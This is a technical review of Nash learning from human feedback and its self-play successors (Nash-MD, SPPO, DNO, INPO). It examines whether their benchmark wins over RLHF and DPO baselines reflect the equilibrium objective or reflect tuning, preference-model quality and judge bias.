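### No sign of cycles

The theoretical case for NLHF rests largely on cyclic preferences, and the PaLM 2 comparisons contain cycles. In one, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat the β = 0.5 variant 50.1% of the time, and that variant beat RLHF 50.1% of the time. A second cycle involves RLHF, self-play and one of the Nash-EMA policies, with win rates between 51.0% and 51.2%.

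All of these margins are within sampling error. The comparisons with larger margins all fit a single ranking, with β = 0.125 at the top and the SFT model at the bottom. People's preferences among summaries of an individual post could still form cycles, since averaging over many posts would hide them. But nothing in the experiment indicates that the best variants did better because they handled cycles.

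Munos and colleagues write in the conference version of their paper that their aim was "not to show the superiority of a method over another one". They add that they did not tune the methods heavily and used the same settings for all the Nash algorithms, which may explain why their results differ from those of the later rerun. In an earlier version, they called Nash-MD-PG "the best-performing method". Citing the experiment as proof that NLHF beats RLHF claims more than they do in the conference version.

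### The 2024 rerun

Calandriello and colleagues kept the same comparison data, model sizes and judge, but trained the policies on XSum articles, even though the preference and reward models had learned from summaries of Reddit posts. They chose settings for each method, then trained it with three random seeds. They compared each run of one method with each run of another on 2,000 prompts and averaged the nine results.

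The rerun included online DPO and an online version of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a relative of DPO whose loss stops widening the gap between two responses' likelihoods once it is large enough. The "RL" row is the reward-model baseline.

| Method | Training signal | Aims at the equilibrium? | Wins against RL | Wins against Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | Preference model | Yes | 79.1% | 62.1% |
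| IPO-MD | Preference model | Approximately | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | Preference model | Approximately | 72.9% | – |
| SLiC | Preference model | No | 72.8% | 52.1% |
| Online DPO | Preference model | No | 72.7% | 52.0% |
| RL | Reward model | No | – | 27.1% |

Nash-MD-PG's margin over the baseline is large compared with the variation between seeds (a standard deviation of 2 points for that comparison), so the 2023 win does not depend on a lucky training run. But online DPO and SLiC beat the baseline by practically the same margin. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO. So a method that can have the same target as RLHF beat the RLHF baseline about as often as Nash-MD-PG did.

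### Was the baseline fair?

The team tuned the RL baseline less than the other methods. For RL, they tried six penalty weights, compared the resulting policies with the SFT model after 10,000 steps, and used the best one as the fixed baseline. For online IPO, online DPO and SLiC, the listed search covered five penalty weights and up to 30,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, giving 75 candidates per method. The team then picked the candidate that did best against the fixed RL checkpoint. The IPO-MD search also covered two values of β, giving 150 candidates.

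The hyperparameter search for Nash-MD-PG is harder to reconstruct because its final penalty weight was 0.008, but the smallest weight in the listed search was 0.1. The 2023 value was also 0.008, so the team may have carried it over.

Retraining with new seeds and testing on different prompts guards against a lucky choice among the candidates, but it does not correct for stopping the RL baseline at a third of the maximum training length. The published comparison does not test whether longer training would have improved the RL policy or led it to exploit flaws in the reward model.

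Another problem is how the team chose the RL policy. Munos and colleagues call their RLHF baseline very strong because it beat the SFT model 99% of the time, more often than any other policy. But nearly all the policies beat the SFT model more than 96% of the time, so this test barely distinguishes them. It can also rank them wrongly. In 2023 the β = 0.125 variant did slightly worse than RLHF against the SFT model (98.2% vs. 99.0%), yet won almost 60% of their direct comparisons. Choosing an RL policy by its win rate against the SFT model could easily miss a setting that would have done better against the Nash methods.

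The two experiments also give a rough idea of how much the procedure matters. Both used β = 0.125 and a penalty weight of 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, and a penalty weight of 0.05 for the baseline, but the win rate rose from 59.8% to 72.9%. Longer training and the choice of checkpoint are the most obvious explanations for the 13-point increase, although there may be unreported differences in learning rates or data. Neither experiment controls for summary length, which can also influence a judge.

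### What produced the gain?

At least four things could explain why Nash-MD-PG beat the baseline: the preference model, the equilibrium objective, the loss function and the tuning. Neither experiment varies them one at a time, but the results narrow the possibilities.

The equilibrium objective is the least likely explanation for Nash-MD-PG's advantage over RL, because Online DPO and SLiC beat RL by the same margin without it. All three methods used a preference model, which RL did not, and had a longer search for good hyperparameters.

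The 2023 fixed-opponent variant used a preference model and lost to RLHF 85% of the time, so a preference model alone is not enough to beat RLHF. It may help when the opponent is strong enough to keep the comparisons informative. The preference model's two-point accuracy advantage over the reward model looks too small to explain a 73% win rate, but that is a guess, and small differences in accuracy can matter more once a policy produces summaries unlike the training data.

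The loss function and its settings matter. Online IPO, which is self-play with a different loss, beat Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time, a slightly bigger margin than the best Nash variant had over RLHF in 2023. It also used a much larger penalty weight and a learning rate more than three times as high, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the loss.

Mixing with the reference policy, Nash-MD's main algorithmic idea, made no measurable difference at the best settings. Online IPO, which does no mixing, won 51.5% of its comparisons with IPO-MD, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. At a lower learning rate, Calandriello and colleagues found that some mixing usually improved IPO-MD's win rate against RL.

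Online IPO and IPO-MD beat all the other methods, but the paper's conclusion that they are therefore closer to a Nash equilibrium does not follow. An equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every opponent, and the rerun compared each method with only five others. The win rates also come from PaLM 2, while the equilibrium that the methods are designed to approach is defined by the smaller preference model.

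### Independent runs

A limited search found no Nash-MD results on summarization from a group outside Google DeepMind. TRL, a popular open-source library for training language models, includes the method. Its documentation page, Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer*, gives an example that trains a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts, but it reports no summarization scores. An earlier version of the page included a command for trying the code on TL;DR with a 14-million-parameter model, which is far too small for a meaningful replication. The trainer is also not fully independent of the original work, because Daniele Calandriello, a coauthor of both Google papers, helped contribute it.

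*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's earlier reward-model RLHF work on TL;DR summarization with openly available Pythia models of several sizes, and documents the implementation choices that made the reproduction succeed. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithm than the plain policy gradient in the two Google experiments. Nash-MD has therefore beaten a simple version of RLHF on this task, but neither Google experiment compared it with the PPO version that OpenAI used.

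## Do the self-play methods that followed support the claim?

The later self-play methods support the claim only indirectly. They are simpler to run than Nash-MD and raise chat models' scores on automatic benchmarks by a lot. But the experiments measure chat, not summarization, and mostly compare self-play with variants of DPO instead of a tuned RLHF run. In the most evenly matched comparison, a Nash-style method beat a reward-based one, but its preferences came from a reward model, so it can't have won by handling cyclic preferences.

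### One player is enough

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved that one policy trained against itself can replace two separately trained players in the preference game. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, they face the same losses in every round because preferences are antisymmetric, so they make the same updates and stay identical. If the learning rule also does nearly as well over time as the best fixed strategy, the average of the policies it produces approaches the equilibrium.

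The SPO algorithm rewards each attempt at a task with its win rate against other recent attempts, and any reinforcement-learning method can then maximize that reward. Experiments compared it with a Bradley-Terry reward model that was continually refitted during training, with everything else kept the same. With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO came close to the exact equilibrium, while the reward model led to a single option. On simulated robots whose preferences followed a true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When some preferences were reversed at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, possibly because a learned reward model averages out noise.

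Swamy and colleagues did not train a language model. They suggest that a reward model might lead to the equilibrium on average if developers refit it often enough. This fits the earlier result that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their win rate against the sampled pool, so RLHF starts to resemble self-play if the pool always comes from the current policy.

### How SPPO works

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently developed a method for language models with almost the same name, SPPO. It starts from the multiplicative-weights update, a classic way to solve such games:

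π_next(y) = π(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π))/Z.

Here η is the step size and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log(π_next(y)/π(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π) − log Z.

Developers can estimate the win rate from samples, which turns the update into a regression problem. SPPO replaces log Z with η/2 and trains the new policy to minimize

[log(π_next(y)/π(y)) − η · (P(y ≻ π) − 1/2)]².

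In SPPO, a response that wins half the time against the current policy should keep its probability, and one that wins more often should gain. In each round, the policy generates five responses to every prompt. A preference model compares them, and each response's average result estimates its win rate against the policy. SPPO then trains the policy on the best and worst responses by this rule and starts the next round from the new policy. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall even if both become less likely.

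The η/2 approximation is exact only if every response has the same win rate, in which case there is nothing to learn. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good and half are bad, good ones beat bad ones 70% of the time, and responses of equal quality tie. Good responses then have a win rate of 0.6 and bad ones 0.4. At η = 1000, the value in the experiments, the exact update roughly doubles the probability of the good responses. SPPO's target would multiply it by e^100, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

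This error matters less than it seems to, because training stops long before it reaches such targets. Divided by η, the update direction for a sampled response is

∇log π_next(y) · [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − (1/η) · log(π_next(y)/π(y))].

This has the form of the Nash-MD-PG gradient for self-play, with a penalty weight of 0.001 and the previous round's policy in place of the reference policy. The main practical difference is that SPPO collects responses once per round instead of at every step.

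The convergence theorem offers little support for the trained models. It requires an exact solution to each regression and a step size η proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. It also applies only to the average of all the policies. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds at η = 1000 and evaluated the individual policies.

### What SPPO beat

The experiments used about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset, with a third of them in each round. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared the responses. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The length-controlled (LC) win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

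| Model trained from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| Iterative IPO, round 3 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| Snorkel (public iterative DPO model) | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |

SPPO also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%, but there were no matching DPO or IPO runs for comparison. The only other trained baseline was a 70-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers and was also trained with iterative DPO. None of the baselines used reward-model RLHF.

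SPPO leads Snorkel by 2.1 points with length control and 0.8 without. Snorkel and the iterative DPO run used the same algorithm, starting model, prompts and preference model, but their length-controlled scores differ by 4.1 points. Implementation details can therefore affect scores by more than SPPO's lead over Snorkel, the better DPO model.

The ranking doesn't follow the Nash objective either. Wu and colleagues say that SPPO and IPO can both solve the game by design, but that DPO lacks this guarantee. On the benchmark, SPPO finished first and their IPO run finished last. Yet IPO beat SPPO when PairRM, whose preferences define the game, compared the final models. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers.

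Another test varied how many responses SPPO used to estimate a win rate. The LC score was 28.3% with only the best and worst responses and 28.5% with all five. The game-theoretic derivation centers on the win rate against the policy, but a much cruder estimate of it worked about as well.

### Repairing SPPO's preference signal

In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PairRM often predicts a near-certain win between two responses that mean almost the same thing, so SPPO trains the policy strongly on a meaningless difference. Their version measures the similarity of the two responses with a separate embedding model and shrinks the win rate further toward 1/2 the more similar they are. It also discourages the policy from giving both responses similar internal representations.

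With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over three rounds, while the repaired version's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. The repaired version's final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.0%, compared with SPPO's 38.8%, though its answers were about 10% longer. The quality of SPPO's preference model therefore partly limited its results, and aiming for an equilibrium does not solve that problem.

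### DNO and INPO

SPPO approximates log Z, but a method can also cancel it by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another:

log(π_next(y)/π(y)) − log(π_next(y′)/π(y′)) = η · [P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π)].

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, DNO, on this equation. In the practical version, GPT-4 ranks several of the policy's responses alongside one of its own. The algorithm keeps pairs with a large difference in quality and applies the DPO loss to them, with the previous round's policy as the reference. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

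Practical DNO uses the DPO loss, which treats the better response as certain to win. In DNO's theory, the target is σ(P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π)), which is at most σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues argue that rescaling the win rates and keeping only clear wins makes the DPO loss a reasonable approximation. But Wu and colleagues call practical DNO essentially the same as iterative DPO, and *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) also describes it as an iterative version of DPO. A good score for practical DNO is therefore at least as much evidence for iterative DPO with well-chosen pairs as for the Nash objective.

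INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), follows the game formulation more closely and keeps the KL penalty. It targets the online mirror descent update, which is closely related to Nash-MD but measures win rates against the current policy.

INPO doesn't need to estimate those win rates. It draws pairs of responses from the current policy and computes the log ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, under both the new policy and Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies. It then fits the new policy's log ratio minus the mixture's to a fixed value, η/2. One comparison is weak evidence of a response's overall win rate, but a least-squares fit averages over many competing responses and recovers the correct difference. This argument requires independent draws from the current policy, so it no longer holds exactly if developers keep only pairs with a large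 margin.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapted INPO to image generators and replaced its squared loss with a logistic one. With this small change, INPO's loss becomes the DPO loss with a mixture of the previous and original policies as its reference.

### An independent test of DNO

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt practical DNO from its published description. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the model wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o rated these and an answer of its own from 0 to 6. Their main rule was to pair responses that scored at least 5 with responses that scored at least two points lower. Later rounds reused some earlier pairs, a step called look-back.

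Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral's from 6.8% to 18.4%. DPO on a fixed dataset reached 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral. The answers also got longer, with the average rising from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral.

Tsai and colleagues then changed parts of the procedure for Llama, in a separate set of runs.

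| Version | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Every change lowered the LC score by 6 to 9 points. The run without look-back started from a different checkpoint; in a matched comparison, removing look-back lowered the score by 10 points. Without GPT-4o's answers, the model kept less than half of its LC gain over the starting model. The theory allows training on another model's answers but doesn't require it, so much of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model.

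However, three of the four changes barely affected the raw win rates. The length adjustment raised the score of the full procedure, which had the longest answers, and lowered the scores of the versions with much shorter answers. Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the adjustment works for answers this long, so it is unclear how much each component matters.

All the results come from single training runs in 2024. In another set of runs, with different scripts and a cap on training steps, the same rating margin gave a length-controlled win rate of 37.7% instead of 43.9%. That 6.2-point difference is about as large as the effect of removing a component. Switching between two learning rates changed the raw win rate against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points.

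The SPPO and online DPO runs in this study finished at 31.3% and 29.9%, slightly below the starting model. Tsai and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for these runs and drew no conclusions about either method. They also didn't test whether DNO handles cyclic preferences.

### How much is an AlpacaEval score worth?

In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the sample answers, rated the training data, served as an opponent and judged the final test. A model could therefore improve its score by sounding more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite research that measured an average bias of about 24% when the same model generates the training data and acts as judge. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the 8B model kept 62% of its LC gain. This suggests the gain doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's ratings, but GPT-4o was still the judge. SPPO has less of this problem because its training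 preferences came from PairRM rather than a GPT-4 model.

AlpacaEval is also easy to exploit. Tsai and colleagues cite a "null model" that gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt and reached an LC win rate of 86.5%. A high score can therefore have little to do with answer quality, though this doesn't show that self-play models cheat. Scores also depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues report 38.8% for the Llama version of SPPO with one GPT-4 judge and 44.8% with another, although they generated new answers for the second test. That six-point difference is nearly three times SPPO's lead over Snorkel.

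High scores don't require a Nash objective either. SimPO, a relative of DPO that assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, reached 44.7% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while SPPO reached 38.8% from the same model. INPO reached 42.6% from a different Llama-3-8B model. A score around 40% is therefore hard to attribute to the equilibrium, though these results don't show that SimPO is better, because they come from separate projects with different training choices.

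### A more equal comparison

Nan and colleagues trained INPO and XPO under similar conditions. XPO is a reward-based method that adds a term to online DPO to encourage exploration. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, and got their preferences from the same reward model. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs per setting. Nan and colleagues' own Nash-style method, DENPO, adds exploration and a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one.

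| Method | AlpacaEval LC win rate (GPT-4 Turbo judge) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8 ± 0.6% | 45.3 ± 2.6% |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8 ± 0.5% | 50.8 ± 1.9% |
| INPO, 2× step size | 44.2 ± 1.8% | 48.6 ± 2.0% |
| INPO, 4× step size | 39.6 ± 1.8% | 38.7 ± 2.4% |
| INPO, 8× step size | 26.8 ± 1.6% | 17.7 ± 5.4% |
| DENPO, 8× step size | 47.9 ± 1.5% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

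At its default step size, INPO beat XPO by about 5 points on both tests, a large gap compared with the variation between runs. XPO generated twice as many responses per prompt, so INPO's lead doesn't come from a larger sampling budget. But the lead depends on tuning, since INPO fell behind XPO at four times the default step size and below the starting model at eight times. DENPO fixed this instability and scored highest overall. The main comparison includes only one setting for XPO.

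The shared reward model gives every response a single score, so the preferences it produces cannot form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, reward maximization and the Nash objective would both favor the highest-scoring response. INPO must have gained its advantage in some other way, possibly through its choice of opponents. INPO compares responses from the current policy, whereas XPO draws half of its responses from the original model, which may become too weak for useful comparisons as training continues. The loss function and the changing reference policy could also have helped.

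XPO also differs from the RLHF baseline in the summarization experiments because it doesn't run reinforcement learning against a reward score. The main comparison doesn't include a PPO run with the same reward model, which would have shown how INPO compares with standard RLHF.
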